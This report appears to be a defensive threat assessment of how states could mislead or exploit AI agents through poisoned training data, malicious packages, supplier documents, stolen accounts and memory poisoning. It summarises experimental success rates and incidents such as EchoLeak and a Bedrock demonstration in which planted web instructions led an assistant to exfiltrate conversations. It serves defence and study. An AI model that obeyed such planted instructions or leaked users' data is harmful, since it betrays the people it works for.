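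DFRLab's figures support the conclusion that propaganda is reaching a place where developers collect text, but not its stronger claim that training data "has already been compromised". What happens to the propaganda after collection depends on the developers' filters and on luck. The 250-document experiment only made models produce gibberish after a trigger, but DFRLab cites it as evidence that so few documents can corrupt a capable model's answers.

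Filters work against known sites. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda domains from their training data, and an agent's owner can block them in searches. Copies of the content on other sites are harder to block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in users' notes on X posts. An agent that never opens a Pravda site could still read the network's claims on Wikipedia.

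A state would not need millions of articles to mislead the research agent. DFRLab suggests that one Russian story had more influence on models because few non-Russian outlets had covered it. Few people write about how a particular alloy cracks, so one false paper could make up much of what the agent finds on the subject.

### Software packages and their descriptions

Coding agents recommend packages partly based on their descriptions. The group TeamPCP exploited this by altering the descriptive metadata of open-source packages. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, which reports Google's findings, AI assistants then recommended malicious packages to developers. The assistants acted on false information, but the developers installed ordinary malware.

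TeamPCP is not known to be a state actor. CyberScoop's *How software development’s speed obsession enabled TeamPCP’s chaos crusade* reports that Google attributes the activity mainly to one person, who worked from South Africa for at least part of the time and seems to want notoriety. The group claims to have made about $90,000 from extortion. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) notes that one of the group's programs wiped machines in Iran, but the choice of target is weak evidence of a government sponsor.

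The group reached a very large number of potential victims but lost its access quickly. In less than four months it put malicious code into more than 1,000 packages, which together had about 500 million downloads a week. Some stayed available for almost 13 hours, while defenders removed others within 15 minutes. On 11 May 2026 the group published dozens of altered packages in about six hours, including one with roughly 12 million weekly downloads, according to the cloud-security firm Wiz.

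In that wave, the altered versions of TanStack, a set of web-development packages, carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of how and where a package was built. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) explains that the attackers had hijacked the project's own release system. The attestations therefore identified the packages' origin accurately but did not show that their contents had been altered.

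States use packages too. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon linked North Korean hackers to the poisoning of trusted packages. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a more patient campaign that the security firm ReversingLabs attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Developers saw useful packages that contained no malicious code but relied on others that did. When a registry removed a harmful package, the group replaced it, and the harmless ones kept their reputation.

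Pezo suspects that the group wrote the packages' documentation to appeal to coding agents. He cites the persuasive descriptions and two cases in which agents used a package from the campaign. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus co-wrote the change that added the package to a cryptocurrency trading program. Two cases are weak evidence of the group's intentions, but they show that a malicious package can get into a project through a coding agent. Later versions of the malware also copied whole projects, including their source code.

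TeamPCP and Famous Chollima used software packages to steal. A package could also return slightly wrong results, as fast16 made simulation software do. Unless the attacker limited the error to one target, every user of the package would receive it, and any of them might report it.

### Suppliers, connected tools and stolen accounts

False documents from suppliers appear much less in the published cases, but companies have ordinary reasons to trust what suppliers send. The utility expects a pump maker to revise service intervals, and the utility's engineers cannot quickly check the new figure. An intruder at the pump maker could change the service bulletin for all customers or send an altered copy to one. The single copy would attract less attention, although a phone call to the maker could expose it.

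A legitimate document can also direct an agent to something an outsider controls. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 web domains whose documentation for AI agents contained references that nobody had claimed. Whoever claims such a reference can decide what an agent finds there. The inventory should therefore include both the document and the links an agent follows from it.

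Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports a growing supply of open-source MCP servers, which connect models to data and software through a common standard. Google's researchers also think faster development has probably reduced scrutiny of outside code. A false demand forecast from an MCP server would look the same to the utility agent as a correct one.

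The list also includes the software between an agent and its model, such as LiteLLM, a library that lets applications switch between models. In March 2026 TeamPCP compromised a maintainer's account and uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM. These versions stole passwords and access keys, and a researcher discovered them when one disrupted his computer. An attacker in the same position might be able to change the text that passes between an agent and its model, though TeamPCP is not reported to have done so.

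With a stolen account, an attacker can go directly to the manufacturer's test files or the utility's sensor history. Changing a password does not always end the access. Aqua, the maker of the security scanner Trivy, replaced its credentials after a break-in it disclosed on 1 March 2026, but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. The company believes the attacker could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones, and a second attack followed on 19 March. CyberScoop reports that TeamPCP breached some organisations three times within a month for similar reasons.

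A state may be able to buy stolen account credentials rather than steal them itself. Infosecurity Magazine describes a financially motivated group that sells stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals, and TeamPCP offered about 4,000 private code repositories for $95,000. An intelligence service could buy through an intermediary, so an investigator who found the original theft would see only the criminal who committed it.

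### The inventory for the two example agents

The inventory below ranks each route from 1 to 6 on access, persistence and precision, where 1 is best for the attacker. Access is how easily an outsider can write to the route, persistence is how long a false value is likely to last, and precision is how well the attacker can choose the victim and the value. The ranks are judgements based on the evidence above, and each organisation should adjust them to its own systems.

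| Route | Research agent | Utility agent | Access | Persistence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Test results, design documents, code repositories | Sensor histories, maintenance records, water analyses | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppliers' documents and email | Material data sheets, emails from patent lawyers | Equipment makers' bulletins | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Connected tools | Patent databases | Weather and demand forecasts | 5 | 5 | 3 |
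| Packages and their descriptions | Libraries that the agent proposes to engineers | Only those inside the agent's own software | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Public web pages | Scientific papers and technical pages | None, unless the owner allows web searches | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Training data | The model's general knowledge of materials | The model's general knowledge of machines | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Adding up the three ranks would be misleading, because access matters much less to an intruder who already has an account. Web pages and packages are attractive to a criminal in a hurry, but a state that can wait is more likely to spend months obtaining an account at the manufacturer or one of its suppliers.

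One reason is that wide reach increases the risk of discovery. Suppose n people receive a false value and each has an independent chance q of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance (q) of noticing that a value is false, and 10,000 people receive it, the chance that at least one of them notices (P) is about 63 per cent. If only one company receives it and is a hundred times as likely to notice, P is 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they help explain why malicious packages with millions of users tend to be removed within hours.

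An attacker with an internal account can also see whether a change has worked, while one who publishes a false paper may never learn whether the research agent found it.

Editing test files directly is precise, but each edit leaves an entry in a log that the victim controls, and a false web page is easier to disown. A state without an account at the manufacturer might therefore begin with papers or data sheets, while one that can already read the test files needs them less.

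The two defenders should therefore start in different places. The utility can close the web route by blocking searches, then concentrate on who can edit its sensor histories and how bulletins arrive. The manufacturer can't cut its research agent off from scientific papers without making the agent much less useful, so the manufacturer has to monitor that route as well as its own test files.

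## Assessing what an agent's memory keeps and acts on

Depending on its memory, the research agent may forget a false paper the day it reads it, or it may save the paper's main claim and rank alloys by it for a year. A false statement from one session can influence a later one only if the software writes it to memory, a search retrieves it for the later task, and the model uses it in a decision.

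### Writing, retrieval and use

Yang and colleagues write the memory after session t as Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), an update from the session's record τₜ, and the notes that the search returns for a request xₜ as cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ). Suppose the utility agent reads a false service interval in session 3. The interval passes the writing stage if M₃ contains it and the retrieval stage in session 40 if c₄₀ contains it. It passes the use stage if the agent then bases a service date on it. Let w be the chance that the software writes the interval to memory, r the chance that a particular later task retrieves it once it is there, and u the chance that the model acts on it once retrieved. The chance of all three is

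P = w × r × u.

A storage rate measures only w. An agent that stores every false item but never acts on one has w = 1 and u = 0. It has done no harm yet, but the items stay in memory, where a future model may read them.

### What the experiments measured

Pulipaka and colleagues, Dash and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues measured the stages separately. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the agent's final behaviour, so its main figures cover all three stages at once. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates one complete attack on a commercial product but gives no success rate.

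| Experiment | Systems | Design | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models that save notes with a memory tool | 700 documents, each carrying a false memory about the user | Writing | 64.2–99.8% for preferences and beliefs; 6.5–97.0% for memories meant to steer actions |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The same six models | Planted memories, each tested in one new session on a related subject | Use, once retrieved | 42–85% for preferences and beliefs; 60–89% for actions |
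| Dash and colleagues | Two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running the same model | 3,240 cases | Writing | 34.25% and 66.67% |
| Dash and colleagues | The same two agents | One later session on a related subject | Influence on behaviour, once written | 17.40% and 64.70% |
| Gao and colleagues | Ten models, three memory designs | 1,227 cases, each run with and without the planted content | All three stages | 62.55% on average |
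| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna | One item planted in the first of 3 to 35 sessions | Writing | 60.8–98.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same five systems | The same sessions | All three stages, per later task | 7.8–21.0% |
| Unit 42 | A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock | One demonstration | All three stages | It worked; no rate |

The papers use the same labels for different things. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean a storage rate, while Yang and colleagues use it to mean success in the session where the planted text first appears, before memory has played any part. Dash and colleagues use "retrieval success" to mean that the stored item influenced a later answer, while Yang and colleagues mean only that the search returned the item.

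GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs at a rate of 99.8 per cent, the highest figure in the table, and Kimi-K2.6 at 95 per cent. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all three stages, the attacker's intended behaviour appeared in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of conversations on a related subject. For agents taking actions, the range was 3.0 to 66.0 per cent. When the later request was unrelated to the planted memory, the attack succeeded in at most 1 per cent of conversations and 5 per cent of agent tasks. The study's results show that 60–89 per cent is the rate of use after retrieval, although its introduction describes it as a retrieval rate.

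The gap between 62.55 per cent in *MemPoison* and 7.8–21.0 per cent in MemoryDojo comes partly from the later tasks. *MemPoison* ended each case with a question designed to draw on the planted content, while MemoryDojo gave the agent a series of ordinary jobs, many of which gave the planted item little chance to affect the result. The MemoryDojo figures are therefore the better guide to how much of the agent's daily work the item affects, and the *MemPoison* figure to what happens when the agent reaches the decision that the attacker cares about. The *MemPoison* figure is more relevant to a state that wants one alloy rejected, because the state needs to influence only the decision about that alloy.

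### Why the same item succeeds in one agent and fails in another

Dash and colleagues found four ways in which an agent comes to write something down. It may obey an explicit instruction to remember, follow a standing policy to save useful information, summarise a session that has ended or grown too long, or turn a finished job into a procedure for next time. A false fact with no instruction attached depends mainly on the standing policy, and policies differ a great deal. OpenClaw stored 8.33 per cent of such facts, and those it stored influenced 5.93 per cent of later answers. HERMES saves more freely, and its figures were 64.50 and 42.12 per cent. Multiplying the two stages gives

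- OpenClaw: 0.0833 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 per cent
- HERMES: 0.6450 × 0.4212 ≈ 0.27, or 27 per cent.

These figures are the most relevant to false facts, since most of the other experiments planted instructions or made-up preferences. Both agents ran on the same model, so the more than fiftyfold difference comes from the software around it. HERMES loads its saved notes at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads them only when the agent decides to search. The study tested only one model and one follow-up session. For email, chat and web pages, it gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block instead of letting the agent fetch it.

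In some products, a separate model writes the agent's notes after each conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five such models and found that between 24.3 and 63.8 per cent of false memories reached storage, depending on the model. An owner who assesses only the main model may therefore overlook the component that determines what the agent remembers.

Once a false item is in memory, whether the agent retrieves it depends mostly on the subject of the next request. In the same study, agents retrieved the planted memory for 90 to 98 per cent of requests on a related subject and 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated requests. This suits a patient attacker, because a false note about one pump usually appears only when someone asks about that pump, so few people have a chance to notice it.

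Memory systems also often store a planted item but fail to retrieve it later. Graphiti, one of the systems in MemoryDojo, kept some form of the item in 98.4 per cent of runs but returned it in only 33.4 per cent of later tasks. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored record contained the item word for word, but the search returned only extracted facts, which did not include it. Even when the item was retrieved, the models acted on it in only 14 to 24 per cent of tasks, depending on the memory system.

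An agent can retrieve a false note without the note changing its decision. To test for this effect, Gao and colleagues removed the planted content and ran the task again. Between 88.9 and 95.7 per cent of the false answers then became correct, so the planted content had caused those errors. They also split some false claims across several records, each plausible alone. For the utility agent, one note might name a pump's bearing and another might list that bearing as tolerant of strong vibration. Such a claim works only if the search returns all the parts together, which it often does not, but filters that check each record before storage have more trouble catching it than they do a single false statement.

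### What repeated attempts add

An attacker with months to spend can plant more than one item. Suppose, purely for illustration, that w = 0.95, r = 0.6 and u = 0.5. One item succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.285, or 28.5 per cent.

If the attacker plants ten items and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.285)¹⁰ ≈ 0.965, or about 96 per cent.

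Halving all three rates cuts the chance that a single item succeeds to an eighth of what it was, about 3.6 per cent, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds to about 30 per cent. Modest improvements at each stage therefore help a good deal, although ten attempts against the better agent are still slightly more likely to succeed than one against the weaker agent.

Real attempts are not independent, because they all target the same agent with the same settings. If its software never stores anything from suppliers' bulletins, ten false bulletins will all fail. In the extreme case, all ten succeed or all ten fail, and the chance of at least one success is only 28.5 per cent. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose half of all agents resist this kind of item completely, and each item has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding against any other agent. The average is still 28.5 per cent,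 but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 50 per cent, since nothing works on the resistant half.

MemoryDojo contains a clear example of such clustering. With the memory system Letta and the untuned attack, the planted item influenced 15.3 per cent of later tasks, all of them in just 16.7 per cent of the runs. If the item had influenced each task independently at that rate, about 65 per cent of runs would have included at least one influenced task. Instead, it failed completely in most runs and succeeded almost every time in the rest. A defender who tests such an agent once and sees no effect therefore learns little about what would happen in another run.

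*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attack on an agent's private memory is limited to that agent, while a compromised shared store, or a compromised summariser that serves a whole fleet, can affect many agents at once. A utility that has a separate agent for each plant but lets them share a set of notes should therefore treat those agents as one target.

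Planted items may also compete for the limited number of notes that a search returns, or seem to support each other. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that plausible premises scattered through an agent's history made models more likely to accept a conclusion that the history did not support. An attacker can also learn between attempts. After Yang and colleagues tuned the planted text to each memory system, the share of runs with at least one success rose from 15–46 per cent to 30–71 per cent. Later attempts may therefore be more likely to succeed than the first, unless an earlier one has alerted the owner.

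"At least one success" is a low bar. One wrong proposal about a service date does little damage if the engineer rejects it or the next proposal is right. A state that wants a pump to wear out needs the agent to repeat the mistake, so the share of decisions it affects matters more than the chance of affecting at least one.

### How a claim loses its source

Memory software shortens what it stores and often drops the source of a claim. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that suggests resuming a particular workflow. The agent's memory summary records it as the user's own workflow, and in a later session the agent treats it as something the user has already approved. The stored text need not contain anything hostile to cause harm, because the agent now gives it the user's authority.

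Xu and colleagues asked summarising models for helpful notes without asking them to track sources, so their figures describe a careless set-up, though probably a common one. On one set of cases, covering banking, chat, travel and office work, the models presented outside content as the user's own history or established procedure 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. Losing the source did not always lead to harm. With notes from one of the larger summarisers tested, the agent carried out the unauthorised action in 49 per cent of those cases.

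A summary can also drop the doubt a speaker expressed. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products a tentative remark that a colleague had been promoted. In every trial, both recorded it as a definite statement of her access rights, while a store that kept the conversation word for word never did. Kwon then gave the claim directly to five models deciding access requests. They wrongly granted access 81 per cent of the time when the claim was stated as definite, and between 0 and 40 per cent of the time when it was stated as probable. Naming an ordinary user as the source of the definite claim substantially lowered the rate for only one model.

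Kwon worked alone with small invented scenarios, so the percentages should not be applied to other agents. The mechanism is still a concern because it can occur without an attacker. A remark that was true in spring can remain in memory as an undated fact in autumn if the correction came in a session the agent never saw. An investigator who finds a false note stated with confidence therefore cannot assume that someone planted it.

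A demonstration on Amazon Bedrock shows that text from a web page can gain the authority of an agent's system instructions. Unit 42 built a travel assistant with memory switched on and gave it the address of a web page containing planted instructions. At the end of the session, which had looked normal to the user, the summariser copied those instructions into the agent's notes. Bedrock adds these notes to the agent's system instructions in later sessions, and the assistant then sent the user's conversations to an outside server.

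Unit 42 ran its demonstration with Bedrock's optional guardrails off and does not call the result a flaw in the platform. Amazon replied that its prompt-attack filter provides effective protection. That filter checks for attempts to instruct the model, so Amazon's reply is more convincing for this demonstration than for a false service interval, which contains no instruction.

Supplier documents can lose their source in the same way. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows planted content from storage to a verified outside effect, describes an agent that reviews a document while registering a new vendor and saves an instruction from it as the supplier's preference. Every combination of agent software and model in the benchmark was susceptible to at least one attack. Similarly, the research agent might read a data sheet that reports early cracking "in preliminary tests by an outside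 laboratory". After summarising it a few times, the agent may keep only the claim that the alloy cracks early, and an engineer who reads the note would have no reason to ask which laboratory ran the tests. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports that such qualifications shifted as a system repeatedly consolidated its notes.

### How an agent's own output becomes confirmation

Suppose the research agent retrieves the note about cracking and writes a report that ranks the alloy low. The report is part of the session record τₜ, so the memory software may turn it into a second note. In the next session, the search then finds two notes that agree and look like separate evidence, even though the second exists only because of the first. Deleting the original note leaves the second in place.

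Yang and colleagues measured how often planted content spread in this way. They excluded retrieved notes from the material that the agent saved after each session, so new copies could come only from the agent's own messages and actions or from the software's rewriting of other entries. Even so, 18 to 40 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such copy. With the tuned attacks, the range was 37 to 63 per cent. The researchers suggest that several matching notes can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

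Dash and colleagues describe agents that revise their saved procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. A harmful step then gains support each time the agent repeats it, and later steps may come to depend on it. Some agents also grade their own past work and prefer to reuse episodes with high grades. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this helps only if the stored grade reflects how useful the episode was. An agent that graded its low ranking of the alloy as good work would tend to consult that episode again.

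Agents can start such a loop without outside help. In *Honest Lying* (2026), agents wrote down wrong explanations for their failures, read them before the next attempt and kept believing them even though the task contradicted them. In some test environments, the agents did worse with this memory than without it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that an agent keeps reusing from one that enters a newly written rule, and adds that neither process has to get worse over time. A defender therefore cannot assume that an adversary caused every self-confirming error. The studies also suggest that an attacker may need to supply only the first mistake.

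Physical outcomes can also seem to confirm false data. If a false vibration limit leads the utility agent to postpone a service, the pump will usually run without trouble for another month. The agent may then record that the longer interval was safe, and this new note contains a true observation, since the pump did keep running. An engineer can break this loop only by checking something outside it, such as the wear on the bearing.

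### From a few sessions to many months

Slow manipulation lasts for months, but most of these experiments covered only two sessions. Pulipaka et al. and Dash et al. each planted an item in one session and looked for its effect in a second. MemoryDojo went up to 60 sessions, which would be six days of work for the utility agent if it works through ten sessions a day.

Within that range, planted items usually lost influence over time. In the longer runs, they influenced fewer tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten for four of the five memory systems. The fifth, Letta, stayed at about 15 per cent, probably because it keeps some notes permanently in the model's context. Yang and colleagues also tested memories that they had filled with around 50 ordinary conversations before planting anything. The planted item then influenced between 0 and 5.3 per cent of later tasks, with no effect on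 Letta. A new agent with an almost empty memory may therefore be easier to mislead than one with a year of work behind it.

Low rates per task can still add up. In the same test, Memora, the system with the 5.3 per cent rate, acted on the planted item at least once in 45 per cent of runs. The attacker planted only one item and did nothing more. A state with continuing access could renew a fading note, and whenever an agent reads a false figure in a maintenance database, it takes in the error again. No one has tested how these effects would balance over a year.

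Over a year the owner may also change the model while keeping the memory. The same tuned item, stored in Graphiti, influenced 9.3 per cent of later tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 0.3 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers also changed the model that processed the notes, so the comparison does not isolate the agent's own judgement. But a note that had no effect under the old model might start to influence tasks after an upgrade, months after anyone would think to look for its source.

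Products in use add little evidence about how long a planted note would keep affecting an agent. Bedrock lets developers keep memories for up to 365 days, so a note could last that long, but that doesn't show it would still affect anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no destructive outbreak of memory poisoning among production agents in the sources it reviewed, but subtle errors in maintenance dates would be unlikely to appear there.

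The laboratory results therefore show that a single outside item can persist into later sessions and change what an agent does. They do not support a percentage estimate of how often this would happen over a year. They are even weaker evidence about slow drift, because each planted claim was false from the start and none of these experiments changed a value gradually.

An owner can roughly estimate w, r and u for its own system by testing a copy of its agent. The utility could load the copy with a year of real notes, place an invented service interval for a non-existent pump in a test bulletin, and run ordinary tasks for several weeks. It would periodically ask the agent about that pump, then check separately whether the interval is in memory, whether the search returned it and whether the proposed service date follows from it. The number of separate runs matters, because an attack with a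 true success rate of 10 per cent would still fail 30 times in a row with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

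## Estimating the damage to research, patents and trade secrets

A state that can influence the manufacturer's research agent could use it to steal the company's secrets or to lead the company into bad decisions. Theft and bad decisions cause different losses, and a state that pursues one may spoil its chances of achieving the other.

### The choice between leaking and misleading

A leak is worth most to a state when it continues for years and reveals each new alloy as the manufacturer develops it. False data puts that at risk, because an engineer who looks into a strange test result may find the intruder. Suppose continued access is worth V to the state, the false data is worth S, and planting it raises the chance of losing the access by q. Planting it pays only if

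S > q × V.

If V is $10 million and q is 0.3, the false data has to be worth more than $3 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a spy service with a good source may decide not to alter the data.

If the manufacturer discovers the manipulation, the state can also lose more than its access. The manufacturer could leave the intruder in place and let it copy false designs. The state might also deceive itself if one of its teams alters a test file and another later steals the altered version. To prevent that, it has to record every false value and tell more people about the operation.

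The conflict matters less when V is small, for example because the manufacturer is about to replace its servers or the state has already copied what it needs. False data can also help the state steal documents, because the research agent sets the confidentiality labels on new ones. If a planted note leads it to label fatigue data as ordinary supplier information, employees may send those reports to a supplier whose email the state already reads.

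### BRICKSTORM, Salesloft Drift and EchoLeak

Public evidence of leaks is much stronger than public evidence of misled agents. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions in the United States that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that gives intruders hidden access to a system. Mandiant, a Google company, had been investigating these intrusions since March 2025. The main victims were law firms, technology companies, and providers of online software and outsourced business services. Google attributes the intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related groups, which it suspects of links to China.

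The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. They put the backdoor on network equipment and similar systems that cannot run the usual security software. In several cases they used legitimate accounts to download code repositories, and they read the email of developers, administrators and people whose work related to China's economic interests. In *BRICKSTORM*, Larsen lists theft of intellectual property among the likely aims.

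Assured (2025) contrasts the 393-day average with an average of 11 days for cyberattacks in general. Part of the gap exists because extortionists announce themselves to their victims. The 393-day average also covers only intrusions that someone eventually found, so the true average may be longer. An investigation does not necessarily end the intruders' access. In one case, they installed a new copy of their malware after the victim began its response, and set it to stay inactive for months.

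BRICKSTORM shows that a group probably working for a state can maintain access for more than a year to the kinds of files a research agent uses. The intruders targeted law firms, which should worry the manufacturer because its patent lawyers hold descriptions of inventions for which it has not yet filed patent applications. Yoder and colleagues do not report that the intruders changed any records or interfered with an AI agent.

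The theft from Salesloft Drift was much faster. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection uses an access token, a digital key that lets one program read another's data without a password. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, exporting large amounts of data and searching it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesloft traced the theft to a breach of its GitHub account that had lasted from March to June.

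*FBI Shares IoCs for Recent Salesforce Intrusion Campaigns* puts the number of victims at more than 700 organisations, a figure that neither Google's report nor the FBI's alert gives. Neither Google nor the FBI names a state. Google uses only the label UNC6395, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) calls the attackers a criminal group.

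The attackers did not have to deceive the chat agent, because its tokens gave them the data directly. The victim's losses in such a theft depend on what the connected account can read. In June 2026 criminals stole tokens in a similar way from Klue, a market-research service. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that one customer, the security company Huntress, lost sales data but no engineering data about its product. A research agent's token may give thieves access to design files.

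Cancelling the tokens does not undo the loss. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) describes extortion using Drift data in January 2026, five months after the theft. It also quotes a security executive who says that other stolen keys keep working until each customer replaces them.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. An outsider could email an employee text containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal files and put some of the files' contents in a web address. The employee's software then loaded that address automatically, which sent the data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

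Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected. The flaw showed that a message alone could make a widely used assistant leak data, but no state or other attacker is known to have used it against a victim. The manufacturer should still check whether the program that displays its research agent's answers loads images or links from the internet. If it does, data may still leak that way, despite the rule that the agent cannot send files outside.

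### How well AI laboratories protect their models

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not well enough protected against theft by states (summarised in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Security reviews put both companies at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A company at level 3 can probably deter criminals but may not stop a sophisticated state operation.

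The rating comes from two people whom the newspaper did not name, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it. Other evidence is consistent with the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that neither company fully met level 3. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

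RAND's scale measures the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a low rating does not show that customers' files are exposed. The danger to the manufacturer is less direct, in that stolen weights, like stolen prompts and skill files, would help a state to rehearse an attack on a private copy of the agent, where the developer would not see the requests. The laboratories seem to take the threat seriously. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

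The same news reports describe an NSA warning that rival states already store stolen data they cannot yet decrypt, expecting to break the encryption one day, and that recent discoveries by AI companies put some encryption at risk. US officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. An alloy recipe that has to stay secret for 15 years may still be valuable when someone can decrypt it, whereas a price list will be out of date by then.

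### Three scenarios of a misled research agent

The following scenarios are invented, and none describes a known operation.

In the first, the manufacturer wants to patent a heat treatment and asks the research agent whether anyone has published something similar. A foreign patent application describes nearly the same treatment, but the agent leaves it out of its summary because an intruder has planted a note in the agent's memory saying that this applicant works only on an unrelated class of steel. The manufacturer files its own application, which patent offices normally publish 18 months after the first filing. If an examiner or competitor then produces the earlier document, the manufacturer may have revealed its refinements without getting a valid patent.

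The state gains free use of those refinements for its own industry, and it knows which document to cite in a challenge. The gain is uncertain, because the examiner will also search for earlier documents and may find this one before the manufacturer's application is published. The manufacturer could then withdraw the application and keep the refinements secret.

A search can also miss a patent application for innocent reasons, such as different terminology, a poor translation, or a delay in adding it to the database. Keeping the complete list of search results, separate from the agent's summary, helps show what happened. If the application is on the list, the agent dropped it, and the notes it retrieved may explain why. If it isn't, an engineer can repeat the search directly with the database's provider. If the application appears only in the repeated search, it may have been added to the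 database recently, or someone may have altered the original results.

In the second scenario, an intruder falsifies a test result. The manufacturer needs an alloy that survives a million load cycles. One specimen survives 1.2 million, but the intruder changes the figure in the test file to 0.8 million. The research agent moves the alloy to the end of the test queue, and the team works on something else. The state has delayed a rival, much as fast16's makers apparently tried to do. If it also copied the true result, it can develop the alloy itself.

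A patient attacker would do better to make a good alloy appear to fail than to make a bad one appear to work. Engineers keep testing an alloy that seems to work, so they would soon find the error, but they rarely return to one that failed. If a manufacturer retests a random 5 per cent of its rejected alloys each year, the chance that a particular false failure goes uncorrected for three years is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent.

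A flawed specimen, a badly calibrated test rig or a typing error could produce the same low figure. The rig's own log could reveal the change, provided the intruder cannot write to it. The manufacturer should also keep the broken specimen and some untested metal from the same batch, so that it can check the result even if an intruder on the network has altered every digital copy.

In the third scenario, engineers ask the agent to propose a library for encrypting the data that a product sends to its maker. An intruder has altered the internal design notes to describe an outdated library as the company standard. The agent recommends it and an engineer approves the change. The state can later exploit a known weakness in every product that uses the library, which gives it a new source of intelligence. Yoder and colleagues think that the BRICKSTORM intrusions may have supplied material for finding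 unknown flaws in software. A group with that aim would save work by planting a flaw in the product.

Even without interference, agents also recommend old libraries because old code is common in their training data. The model's origin is another possible cause. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Such differences do not prove intent, but the manufacturer should record which model and version made each recommendation.

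To find out why an agent recommended an outdated library, engineers need a copy of the design notes and other documents it read at the time. They can then repeat the request several times with and without the design notes. If the agent recommends the library only when it reads the notes, the notes are the likely source, and their edit history should show which account changed them.

### A simple estimate of the loss

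For a manipulation that affects a steady flow of decisions, the loss is

L = a × c × T,

where a is the number of decisions affected per month, c is the average cost of each, and T is the number of months until discovery. When the main cost is the delay from a single decision, the loss is the monthly cost of the delay multiplied by T. The figures below are invented, and each company should replace them with its own.

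| Scenario | Decisions affected | Cost of each | Time to discovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent search | One every four months | $60,000 in fees and redrafting | 24 months | 6 × $60,000 = $360,000 |
| Test result | One alloy | $150,000 per month of delay | 24 months | 24 × $150,000 = $3.6 million |
| Code recommendation | Two a month | $5,000 to replace the library | 6 months | 12 × $5,000 = $60,000 |

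The last figure covers only the repair. If someone exploits the weak library before the manufacturer replaces it, customers' losses could be far larger.

The estimate should count only the extra errors that the attacker causes. If the agent normally misses a relevant patent in 5 per cent of searches and the manipulation raises that to 8 per cent, the attacker is responsible for the misses in three of every hundred searches. If a reviewer corrects a wrong decision in time, the estimate should count only the cost of the review.

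An attacker who keeps adding false results makes late discovery much more expensive. Suppose a alloys are wrongly rejected each month, and each rejection costs m dollars per month until someone corrects it. The earliest rejections have been costing money for the whole period and the latest for almost none of it, so the total is about

L = a × m × T² / 2.

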